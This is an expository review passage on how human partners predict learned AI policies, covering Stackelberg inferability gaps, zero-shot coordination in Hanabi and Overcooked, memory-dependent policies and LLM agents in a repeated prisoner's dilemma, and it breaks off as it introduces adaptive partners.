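# Predictability of learned cooperative policies to human partners

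## Policies, partners and the games used to study them

Human–AI coordination is the study of how people and artificial agents carry out a task together when the result depends on what both of them do. Examples include a driverless car and a pedestrian at a crossing, or a robot and a cook who share a kitchen. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour until high rewards come regularly. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. The person working beside the agent can't see this rule and has to predict what the agent will do next from the actions they have seen, often only a few. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes other agents as often the most complex part of an agent's surroundings, since their policies may be random,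 may change, or may depend on private information, and there is usually little time to watch them.

Most of the research uses common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that pure common interest is only part of the problem of cooperation, and that mixed motives bring in trust and deception. A common payoff removes the reason to deceive, but a wrong prediction about a partner can lower everyone's reward. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play well and leave it a reward of 3, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the agent expects its partner to play well and earn them both 8,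 but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result available.

### Four kinds of policy

In its most general form, a policy is a map from histories to probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the history at time *t* as the sequence of all states visited and actions taken so far, ending in the current state; for each such history the policy supplies a probability for every available action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy may spread it over several. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a history-dependent policy also on what came before. The two distinctions are independent of each other, and *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines all four combinations. A driver who approaches a crossing where someone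 is waiting could follow any of them:

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless** | Always stops | Stops seven times in ten, in no particular order |
| **History-dependent** | Stops for every second person | Stops nine times in ten in the month after a near miss, and about half the time otherwise |

Terms vary somewhat between authors. Grand-Clément calls a memoryless policy "stationary" and uses "Markovian" for a wider class of policies that may also depend on the time step. Whether a policy counts as memoryless also depends on how the state is described. If the state includes whether the driver stopped last time, the driver who stops for every second person has a memoryless policy. In practice, the pedestrian needs to see the facts on which the policy depends, and one who arrives at the crossing for the first time does not know whose turn it is.

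Memoryless deterministic policies are the easiest to put into practice. A history-dependent policy may require a full record of past events, and Grand-Clément notes that randomisation is awkward to justify in a field such as medicine, where it means leaving part of the choice of treatment to a random number generator. For an agent that acts alone, knows how its environment works and sees its full state, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal. The same holds when the agent has a partner whose policy is known, fixed and memoryless, because such a partner is in effect part of the environment. Randomness or memory can help when the partner reacts to the agent, or when the agent still has something to learn.

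### The two-door game

Two players each choose a door, left or right, at the same time and without talking. If they choose the same door, each gets 1 point, and otherwise both get nothing.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given partner policy. Suppose the partner chooses left with probability *p*. Choosing left then earns *p* on average and choosing right earns 1 − *p*, so the best response is left when *p* is above one half, right when it is below, and either door when it is exactly one half. If the partner goes left 70% of the time, always going left earns 0.7 on average, while going left 70% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

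If both players always go left, neither can gain by switching, and the same is true if both always go right. Each arrangement earns the full point, and the rules favour neither. They are conventions, like the side of the road on which a country drives. Dafoe and colleagues give that as an example of what a self-driving car has to know about local practice.

Whether a policy is deterministic depends only on the policy, but whether it is predictable also depends on what the partner already knows. A stranger who meets an agent that always goes left, without knowing which door it favours, has a one-half chance of winning the first round. The chance is the same against an agent that tosses a fair coin. After seeing the first agent go left once, a stranger who knows that it never varies can win every later round, while the chance of winning each round against the coin-tossing agent stays at one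 half.

The inference is more complicated when an agent's choice depends on earlier rounds. An agent that changes doors every round is fully deterministic too, but a partner who repeats the door they last saw it choose will lose every time. An agent that copies its partner's previous door is easy to work with if the partner always chooses the same door, but two such agents that start at different doors will swap doors every round and never match.

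### Self-play, cross-play and first meetings

Agents usually learn their conventions in self-play, by training with copies of themselves. Two copies that learn the two-door game will settle on one door, and which one depends on chance early in training. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) states that many collaborative tasks have several strategies that are optimal in self-play, and that separately trained agents are not guaranteed to learn compatible ones.

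Cross-play exposes the mismatch by pairing agents that did not train together. In the two-door game, every agent would score 1 in self-play, but pairs drawn from separate training runs would average about one half, because about half the pairs would have learned different doors and would fail every time. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, treat cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, reasoning that agents which cannot coordinate with another run of their own training method are unlikely to coordinate with a human. This is a sensible filter, but passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, since two runs of one method may share habits that no person has.

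Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner at the first meeting, without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a larger version of the two-door game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. They can't tell the levers apart, so they can only guess, for an expected reward of 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9, both should pull it, because it is unique and each player can find it independently, while guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11. In self-play, two copies of an agent train together and can always agree on a lever worth 1, so they don't learn to pull the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues instead train an agent with partners whose levers have shuffled labels, a method they call other-play, and the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever. Other-play has more than one optimal solution in some games,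 and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a tie-breaking rule for these.

It is less clear how far this applies to people. In the strict version of the problem, the partner is also an agent designed to work with partners it has not met, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* observes that agents trained in this way fail with partners who use specialised conventions. People bring conventions, and they also use labels, which Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude. For example, someone facing two doors may feel that left comes first. The related field of ad hoc teamwork makes weaker assumptions about the partner and usually lets the agent learn about its teammates as they play.

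### Predictable, legible, explicable, inferable

Researchers long used several words, not always consistently, for behaviour that an observer can make sense of. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) sorted these terms by what the observer already knows and what they are trying to work out.

*Explicability* is how closely an agent's behavior matches what an observer who knows its goal expects. In one grid-world illustration, an observer expects a robot to go straight to its target, but the robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The detour is sensible but inexplicable to an observer who does not know about the arm.

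*Predictability* concerns which plan the agent is following, again given a known goal. A plan is more predictable when there are fewer ways to complete it after the observer has seen its beginning. If several equally short routes lead to the target, each is explicable, but a first step that leaves two routes open is less predictable than one that leaves a single route. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Once the robot has started on its detour, the observer may know exactly how it will continue and still find the whole trip odd.

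*Legibility* is how easily an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. If the grid has three possible targets, a legible robot moves early in a direction that makes sense for only one of them.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) quantifies the same distinctions. Legibility is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing part of the behaviour, and predictability is the probability they assign to the way it continues. Explicability depends on the distance between the agent's plan and the nearest plan that the observer expected. Partners who must act at every moment often can't be expected to forecast a whole route. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), which computes policies that are easy to anticipate, therefore has the observer guess only the next action or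 the next state. It also distinguishes how well people forecast the agent's behaviour from how predictable they think the agent is, since the two do not always agree.

All of these notions concern a single encounter. Chakraborti and colleagues regret that the literature had paid so little attention to repeated encounters, and they suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to an agent's quirks. Inferability applies to repeated encounters. It is how quickly a partner can estimate the agent's policy from its past actions, and *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with legibility. In the paper's model, an agent keeps to one fixed strategy, which may be random, while its partner responds to the frequencies of the actions seen so far. The inferability gap is the reward the agent loses because the partner has to estimate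 the strategy instead of knowing it. If the strategy is deterministic and the interaction is a repeated one-shot game, the gap disappears after one interaction.

In the two-door game, an agent can be legible and explicable without being predictable. The agent that always goes left is perfectly legible, since everyone knows that it wants to match, and either door would be an explicable choice. At the first meeting, a partner has only an even chance of guessing which door it will choose, but can infer its policy after one round. If an agent instead goes left 70% of the time, a partner can learn that percentage to any accuracy, given enough rounds, but will still guess wrong in three rounds out of ten.

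### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence on larger tasks comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. At each step, a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The game has five kitchen layouts. Some are so cramped that the cooks get in each other's way, and in one layout neither cook can serve a soup alone.

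Both players see the whole kitchen, so the main unknown is where the other cook will step next and which job they will take on. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when a finished soup is waiting and a second pot still needs an onion. The person would do best to add the onion and let the agent serve the soup, but seems to be going for a dish. An agent that expects the best play from its partner also keeps heading for the dishes, so nobody adds the onion.

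*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack in each colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. Each hint uses a token. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. The maximum score is 25. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, under which a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Hu and colleagues let the team keep the points it has earned, so results from different papers are not always comparable. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that process images and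 text, describes the two-player version as widely used in research on zero-shot coordination.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to fully identify the 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out one red card without giving its number, the holder can conclude that the card is probably playable, since the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Each player must work out why the other chose a particular hint and predict how the other will interpret their own. A deterministic policy can help if the listener knows it, because a hint that a teammate would give only in certain situations rules out all the others. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that people can arrive at a simple convention,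 such as hinting at cards that are playable now, without discussing it. But agents trained in self-play have learned rules in which an arbitrary colour stands for an arbitrary position in the hand. Such rules need prior agreement, and a human partner has no way of guessing them.

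## Theory of inferring a fixed but random strategy

Karabag and colleagues base their account of inferability on the Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader can commit to a random strategy by fixing the probability of each action. In the standard version, the follower knows these probabilities but not which action will come next. In their version, the follower has to estimate the probabilities. A driverless car fits the role of leader because its manufacturer fixes the software before the car encounters other road users.

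### The model

The leader has *m* actions and takes action *i* with probability *xᵢ* in every encounter, regardless of what happened before. These probabilities make up its strategy, *x*. The follower has *n* actions. Before encounter *k*, they have seen the leader act *k* − 1 times, and they estimate each action's probability as the share of those encounters in which the leader took it. They respond as if this estimate, x̂ₖ, were the true strategy. A pedestrian who has seen a car stop at three of four crossings acts as if it stops 75% of the time.

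Let SR(*x*) be the leader's expected reward in an encounter when the follower knows *x*, and let IRₖ(*x*) be the leader's expected reward in encounter *k* when the follower relies on the estimate of *x*. The inferability gap in encounter *k* is SR(*x*) − IRₖ(*x*). The count starts at the second encounter because the follower has no data in the first and might do anything.

A more random strategy is harder to estimate. The model measures randomness by the stochasticity level,

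ν(*x*) = √( Σ *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*) ),

where the sum runs over the leader's actions. Each term is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that records whether the leader took action *i*. A deterministic strategy has a level of 0. With two actions, the level is about 0.42 if the leader takes one of them 90% of the time, 0.65 at 70%, and 0.71 for a fair coin, which is the maximum.

### The car and the pedestrian

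A car approaches a pedestrian who stands close to the road and wants to cross. The car has the right of way. It gains 2 by driving on without a stop and loses 8 if it has to brake in an emergency. Crossing is worth 2 to the pedestrian, less 1 for the risk of a fine if they step out before the car has yielded. They choose at the same moment, and the table gives the car's reward first:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
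|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

Suppose the car stops with probability *p*. Waiting earns the pedestrian 2*p* on average, while crossing always earns 1, so a pedestrian who knows *p* waits if *p* is above one half. The car then earns 2 whenever it proceeds, for an average of 2(1 − *p*). Its best strategy is to stop just over half the time, which earns it almost 1.

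A pedestrian who has seen the car only once has an estimate of either 100% or 0%. They wait if the car stopped, which happens with probability *p*, and cross if it did not. When the car next proceeds, it therefore gains 2 with probability *p* and loses 8 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average return is

(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 8(1 − *p*)) = (1 − *p*)(10*p* − 8).

At *p* just above one half, this comes to about −1.5. For any *p* above one half, the gap is 10(1 − *p*)². It arises when the pedestrian saw the car proceed last time and so decides to cross, but the car proceeds again and loses 10 points. The last column of the next table gives the return when the pedestrian has seen nine encounters and waits if the car stopped in at least five of them.

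| Probability that the car stops | Informed pedestrian | After one observation | After nine observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.5 | about 1 | about −1.5 | about −1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car that always stops has no inferability gap from the second encounter on, but its return is zero. After one observation, the car that stops 90% of the time loses half its return to the pedestrian's mistakes but still does better, and 0.9 is the best stopping probability at that point. The best probability falls to about 0.84 after three observations and about 0.76 after nine, so the car can act more randomly as the pedestrian learns.

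A car that never stops has no gap either. After one encounter the pedestrian knows what it will do and crosses anyway, because crossing earns 1 and waiting for a car that won't stop earns 0. The car brakes hard every time and averages −8. The gap can also be negative. If the car stops 40% of the time, an informed pedestrian always crosses and the car averages −4.8. A pedestrian who has made only one observation sometimes waits by mistake, which raises the car's average to −2.4. The gap therefore measures how much the leader loses from the follower's ignorance, and a designer who minimised it alone could choose a very bad strategy.

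### From estimation error to lost reward

For other games, Karabag and colleagues bound the gap by tracing how an error in the estimate changes the response, and how that changes the leader's reward. They scale the rewards so that each player's best and worst outcomes differ by 1. They start with a follower of bounded rationality, who picks each response with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). At λ = 0 the follower chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the follower chooses the best response more reliably.

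The estimate comes from *k* − 1 independent draws. The number of times action *i* occurs has variance (*k* − 1)*xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*), so its share of the draws has variance *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*)/(*k* − 1). Adding these up over all actions gives the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true strategy:

E‖x̂ₖ − *x*‖² = ν(*x*)²/(*k* − 1).

The average distance is at most the square root of this, ν(*x*)/√(*k* − 1).

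An error in the estimate changes the follower's response. Because the response varies smoothly, its probabilities move by at most λ√(*nm*)/2 times the size of the error. The leader's expected reward in turn changes by at most √*n*/2 times the change in the response. Multiplying the three quantities and adding up encounters 2 to *K* gives the bound:

total gap ≤ Σ λ*n*√*m* ν(*x*) / (4√(*k* − 1)).

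Here λ is the follower's rationality, *n* the number of follower actions, *m* the number of leader actions, ν(*x*) the leader's stochasticity level and *k* the encounter number. The total loss grows no faster than √*K*, so the average loss per encounter shrinks towards zero. The bound for a single encounter halves if the follower has four times as many observations or if the leader's strategy has half the stochasticity level.

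The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. If both players have two actions and the leader tosses a fair coin, it is λ/(2√(*k* − 1)). At λ = 100, the follower would need 2,500 observations before the bound fell below 1, which is the most the leader could lose in one encounter. At λ = 5, seven observations are enough. The bound is more useful for showing what the loss depends on. It rises with λ because a more rational follower reacts more sharply to a small error in the estimate. A follower with λ = 0 ignores the leader, so the leader loses nothing by being hard to predict.

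### Followers with a sharp decision boundary

A fully rational follower always takes the response with the highest expected payoff, so the pedestrian's response no longer shifts gradually. The pedestrian waits if the estimate is above one half and crosses if it is below. The smooth argument fails at one half, where a tiny error in the estimate can reverse the decision, but elsewhere an error may have no effect.

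Karabag and colleagues therefore bring in *d*(*x*), the distance from the leader's strategy to the nearest boundary. An estimate that misses by less than *d*(*x*) still leads to the right response. The average miss is at most ν(*x*)/√(*k* − 1), so by Markov's inequality the probability of a miss larger than *d*(*x*) is at most ν(*x*)/(*d*(*x*)√(*k* − 1)). A wrong response costs the leader at most 1, which gives

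total gap ≤ Σ ν(*x*) / (*d*(*x*)√(*k* − 1)).

Each term is 0.75/√(*k* − 1) for the car that stops 90% of the time and 50/√(*k* − 1) for the car that stops 51% of the time. Most of this difference comes from the distance to the boundary, because the two stochasticity levels, 0.42 and 0.71, differ by less than a factor of two.

A sharper estimate of the same probability shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. The total loss over any number of encounters therefore stays below a constant, and a rational follower eventually responds correctly to any fixed strategy that is not on the boundary, though this can take a very long time. If the loss from one encounter is at most 1, the constant is about 16 for the car that stops 90% of the time and about 40,000 for the one that stops 51% of the time.

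A second game shows that much of this delay is unavoidable. Its follower has the pedestrian's payoffs, while the leader earns 1 if it proceeds and the follower waits, and 0 otherwise. With an informed follower, the leader can earn almost 1/2, but to get within ε of that, it has to stop with a probability between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε. The follower should wait for a leader that stops with probability 1/2 + ε and cross in front of one that stops with probability 1/2 − ε. Telling these two leaders apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, as with two slightly biased coins, and until then the follower treats them nearly alike. It waits for the less cautious leader at most half the time, so that leader earns at most about 1/4, and the more cautious one can't earn much more.

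For ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.01 in every encounter up to the 254th. The early losses are much larger. In the second encounter, the leader that stops 51% of the time earns about 0.25 instead of 0.49. The sharper upper bound is also of order 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, so it nearly matches the theorem's lower bound.

More observations do not help when the leader's strategy is on the boundary itself. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) gives an example in which the leader's best strategy earns 1/2 if the follower knows it exactly. The follower's estimate becomes more accurate with more observations, but after any finite number it still falls on the wrong side of the boundary about half the time, and the leader earns 0 on average. The paper proves that such a loss persists in any game where the leader has two actions, its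 best commitment is random, and its reward drops abruptly at that commitment.

Their remedy is to move the strategy a small distance, or margin, inside the region where the follower gives the desired response. The follower's estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√*N* after *N* observations. If the margin shrinks slightly more slowly than the error, then as *N* grows the follower becomes more likely to give the desired response and the leader loses less by keeping the margin. In simulated security games, where a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker has seen a limited number of the defender's choices, the adjusted strategies did much better on average than the textbook optimum, even with many observations. If the best commitment is deterministic, the leader should play it without a margin.

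### How long the advantage of predictable strategies lasts

Karabag and colleagues also simulated the car with a pedestrian of bounded rationality over 100 encounters. If this pedestrian knows the car's strategy, the best stopping probability is 0.53 for λ = 100 and 0.77 for λ = 5, because the car needs a wider margin with a less reliable pedestrian. When a pedestrian with λ = 100 had to learn the strategy, the car that stopped 53% of the time had still done worse than more predictable cars after 100 encounters, though it would eventually do better.

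A larger simulation used 10,000 random games with four actions per player. The leader's payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the follower's payoffs was the average of the leader's payoff and a new random number. The players therefore agreed about many outcomes but not all. For each game, the researchers looked for the strategy that maximised SR(*x*) − *c*ν(*x*)², where *c* sets the penalty on randomness, and then simulated 100 encounters with a follower with λ = 100.

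With the heaviest penalty, *c* = 100, the search produced deterministic strategies, which reached their final return as soon as the follower had seen one action. The strategies with no penalty had a higher return in the long run, but they trailed for about the first 45 encounters and were still short of their long-run return after 100. Because these figures are running averages that include the early losses, the more random strategies must have begun to earn more per encounter before the 45th. The crossover also depends on the generated games, in which the players' payoffs had a correlation of about 0.7. A different mixture of shared and opposed interests would move it.

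A person who works with the same robot every day may encounter it 45 times in an afternoon. A pedestrian may never meet the same car that many times, but they could learn from other cars that run the same software.

### When randomness is worth its cost

If both players receive the same reward, a leader has no reason to randomise with an informed follower. A random strategy's expected reward against the follower's best response is an average over the leader's actions, so at least one of those actions must earn that much or more against the same response. If the leader always takes that action, the follower's best response to it will earn at least as much. A follower who has to learn the leader's strategy can also identify a deterministic one from a single observation.

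Karabag and colleagues extend this to games in which the players' interests almost coincide. They calculate half the difference between the two players' payoffs in each outcome, and define α_z as the largest of these values minus the smallest. In a common-payoff game α_z is 0. If the follower has a single favourite outcome, then from the second encounter on, the best strategy under inference earns at most 2α_z less than the best strategy under full information. To achieve this, the leader always takes the action that belongs to the follower's favourite outcome. After one encounter the follower knows which action to expect and plays its own part of that outcome, which is also close to the leader's own favourite.

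The two-door game has two equally good outcomes, so it doesn't meet the condition of a single favourite. The conclusion still holds, since a follower who has seen an agent choose left has only one sensible reply. In the car game the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because α_z is 0.75 after scaling, which makes the bound on the loss 1.5 when the largest possible loss is 1.

A similar result holds in games where the players' interests are nearly opposed, but for a different reason. The leader often needs to randomise, but it can choose the mixture that limits the follower's payoff the most, and any mistake by the follower works in the leader's favour. Muthukumar and Sahai describe a game of pure conflict in which the leader earns 1/2 against a fully informed follower and 3/4 against one who has seen a single action. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the follower observes more actions.

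Randomness and inferability conflict mainly between these extremes, when the players share enough interests for mistakes to hurt both but not enough for a deterministic strategy to suffice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses such a game. The leader takes its first action with probability *p* and earns 3 + *p* while *p* is below one half. Above one half, the follower switches responses and the leader earns only 1 + *p*. If both players moved at once, the leader would always take its first action and earn 2. By committing to *p* = 1/2, it earns 3.5, provided that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The paper attributes the whole gain of 1.5 to randomising. But by the paper's own formula, a leader that commits to never taking its first action already earns 3. Randomness therefore adds only the last half point, and to get all of it the leader must choose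 exactly the probability at which the follower is indifferent between its responses.

Randomness helps the leader much more in a "tug of war" that Karabag and colleagues analyse. Each player picks a number. The leader wins if the sum lies between 0.01 and 5, and the follower wins if it lies between −5 and −0.01. A follower who could predict the leader's number could always choose one that wins, so a deterministic leader would have no gap and no wins. If the leader instead draws its number from a normal distribution, the best standard deviation against an informed follower is about 4.8, and the leader wins about 24% of the time. If the follower has to estimate the leader's average from one earlier number, the estimation error adds to the spread of the sum. The leader can then reduce its standard deviation to about 3.4 and win just as often as before.

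### How far the assumptions hold

The leader in this model never changes its strategy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes the best informed return, known as the Stackelberg value, as the most that a fixed strategy can earn from a strategic learner. A leader that varies its strategy can sometimes earn more. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) constructs games in which such a leader earns more in every round against "mean-based" learners, who favour whatever has worked best on average so far. These include a follower who counts frequencies and picks the best response. More sophisticated learners, who could not have gained by systematically swapping one action for another, hold the leader to roughly the Stackelberg value. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that planning the leader's best sequence of actions against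 a given learner can be computationally hard. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* considers leaders that commit to an algorithm that reacts to past play.

In the car game, much depends on how the follower counts. A car could stop at the first encounter, proceed at the second, and keep alternating. Whenever it is about to proceed, it has stopped in more than half of the past encounters, so a pedestrian who only counts will wait. Without any randomness, the car averages 1 point per encounter, the most that any fixed strategy could approach with an informed pedestrian. A real pedestrian would probably notice the pattern within a few crossings and step out whenever the car was due to proceed.

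People may start with expectations, but the model's follower has none. In Karabag and colleagues' driving study, most participants first guessed that the other car would stop half the time. The theory includes a follower, here a pedestrian, who assumes that each car either stops 99% of the time or proceeds 99% of the time. This pedestrian keeps changing their mind about a car that stops just over half the time, and the car again averages about −1.5 in the second encounter. A follower who weights all past encounters equally would also be slow to notice a software update, because the old version's actions would remain in the count.

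A strategy may look random only because the follower can't see what it depends on. The car's decision might be a fixed function of its exact distance from the pedestrian. The pedestrian can't judge that distance precisely, so sees a car that sometimes stops and sometimes doesn't. The guarantee that a deterministic strategy has no gap after one encounter would then not apply. For games with several visible states, Karabag and colleagues have the follower keep a separate count for each state. The number of encounters needed still grows roughly as 1/ε², but each state has to come up often enough to be learned, and the follower must care only about the immediate reward.

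The leader's commitment raises a different problem. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it before moving. Fixed software may satisfy the first condition, but an agent that keeps learning after its release does not. A follower who learns from experience does not see the commitment before moving, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that a leader with an unobservable policy is not a leader. Partial observation may sometimes be enough. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) considers followers who can tell some courses of action apart but not others. An experiment with random games suggested that distinguishing just two groups of actions preserves most of the value of commitment, although the paper leaves a proof to future work.

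To choose its strategy well, the leader must also know the follower's payoffs, because they determine where the decision boundary lies. Muthukumar and Sahai state this assumption explicitly. Suppose the designers of the car set its stopping probability at 0.6 to leave a margin above one half, and expect a return of 0.8 once pedestrians have learned this probability. If the risk of a fine bothers pedestrians only half as much as the designers thought, crossing is worth 1.5 to them, and they will wait only for a car that stops more than 75% of the time. They will learn the car's strategy correctly and cross in front of it, and its average return will be −3.2.

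## Theory of inferring a policy with memory

The partner of an agent that ignores the past has to learn one set of action probabilities for each situation. If the agent's choices also depend on earlier events, it can act differently in situations that look the same, so its partner has more to learn.

### Counting the situations

Suppose an agent in an environment with ten states follows a deterministic memoryless policy. A partner who has seen it act once in each state knows the whole policy. If the agent's choice also depends on the previous state, the partner may have to see it act in up to 10 × 10 = 100 situations, and each further step of memory multiplies that number by ten. With two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memoryless policies and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, policies that also use the previous state.

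Because situations repeat, learning takes longer than these counts suggest. If each observation is of a situation chosen at random, a partner needs about 29 observations on average to see all ten situations and about 519 to see all hundred. After 30 observations, the chance that the next situation is familiar is 96% if there are ten situations and 26% if there are a hundred.

If the policy is random, the partner needs even more observations, because the error in an estimated probability shrinks only with the square root of their number. For an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the typical error after 100 observations is 5 percentage points. A partner who wanted this accuracy in every situation would need at least 1,000 observations for ten situations and 10,000 for a hundred.

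These figures are for a partner who learns each situation separately. People also look for patterns, but they don't know in advance how many past steps a rule depends on. Someone who has seen an agent act once in each of ten states may think they know its policy until it acts differently in a state they have already seen.

Memory can also take the compact, explicit form of a finite-state machine, which has a few internal modes and a table that gives the action and the next mode for each combination of mode and observation. With two modes and ten observable states, the table has 20 entries instead of 100, even if the current mode depends on something that happened long ago. The driver who becomes more careful for a month after a near miss has roughly two modes, though a pedestrian can't see which one the driver is in.

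### Deterministic policies that look random

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) use agents that cycle through their actions in a fixed order, repeating each one for a fixed number of steps. Only the starting point is random. With four actions and three steps per action, an agent might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

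A partner who remembers only the last action can do no better than guess that this agent will repeat it, which is wrong a third of the time. A partner who knows the run length and remembers the last three actions can predict every step. If all three actions are the same, the agent moves on, and otherwise it repeats the last one.

Here a person can infer something about the hidden variable, the agent's position in its run, from the sequence of actions. Other hidden variables may not affect the sequence in a way that reveals them, like the exact distance that the pedestrian couldn't judge in the car example. A robot might turn left at a junction when its battery is above a certain level and right when it is below. If each is equally likely on every visit, regardless of earlier visits, a person who can't see the battery level can't learn to predict the turn correctly more than half the time,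 however long they watch. A battery display would solve the problem without changing the policy.

People may also overlook a variable that they can see. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents run by five commercial language models in a game where they tried to keep their penalties low. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but it changed how all five models played. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time when the largest penalty was 0.1 and 91% of the time when it was 20. A partner who had learned to predict Grok at one scale would have predicted it badly at the other, and would have had little reason to suspect that the scale mattered.

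### Rules that differ only after a deviation

The game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In Han and colleagues' version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Defecting always lowers a player's own penalty in the current round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their interests are partly opposed, unlike in a common-payoff game.

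Three well-known rules for this game need at most one round of memory. Always-cooperate needs none. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

| | First move | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
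| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

If the partner always cooperates, only the first two columns apply, and the rules agree in both. The partner therefore learns no more about which rule the agent follows from a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation than from one.

A single defection by the partner distinguishes always-cooperate from tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which both defect in the next round. If the partner cooperates in that round, tit-for-tat then returns to cooperation, while win-stay-lose-shift keeps defecting until the partner defects again. If the partner defects only in the first of three rounds, the partner's total penalty is 4 against always-cooperate, 12 against tit-for-tat and 20 against win-stay-lose-shift, compared with 6 for three rounds of mutual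 cooperation.

The same problem arises in common-payoff games, where a good partner has even less reason to experiment. In the two-door game, someone who always goes left can't distinguish an agent that always goes left from one that copies its partner's last door. If this person goes right once by mistake and returns to the left in the next round, the first agent will also go left in that round, but the copying agent will go right. The person learns how the agent responds to a mistake only after making one, when they most need to know what it will do.

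Han and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to identify the rules behind 20,000 records of ten moves each. They compared every record with these three rules and always-defect. Several rules often prescribed the same moves, and the procedure then returned all of them because no method could have separated them on that evidence. Most records fitted none of the four rules exactly. The share that fitted exactly one rule ranged from 3.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with larger penalties to 72.1% for Qwen3 with the smallest penalties.

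When a record fitted no rule, a neural network chose the closest rule. It labelled almost 95% of the tit-for-tat records this way, so the label indicates at most a resemblance to tit-for-tat. The network was trained on simulated players whose rules were known, and it identified 98.5% of them correctly when they made few or no errors, but only 81% when a fifth of their moves were errors. In all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. A partner who expected a model to copy their last move would often have been wrong.

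### When the partner adapts without limit

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learning method can guarantee good cooperation with a partner who also adapts. The learner knows the game's payoffs but not the partner's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The game never ends, and the learner's score is its long-run average reward. The learner's adaptive regret is how far this score falls below what it would have earned by taking the best single action from the start, accounting for how the partner would have responded.

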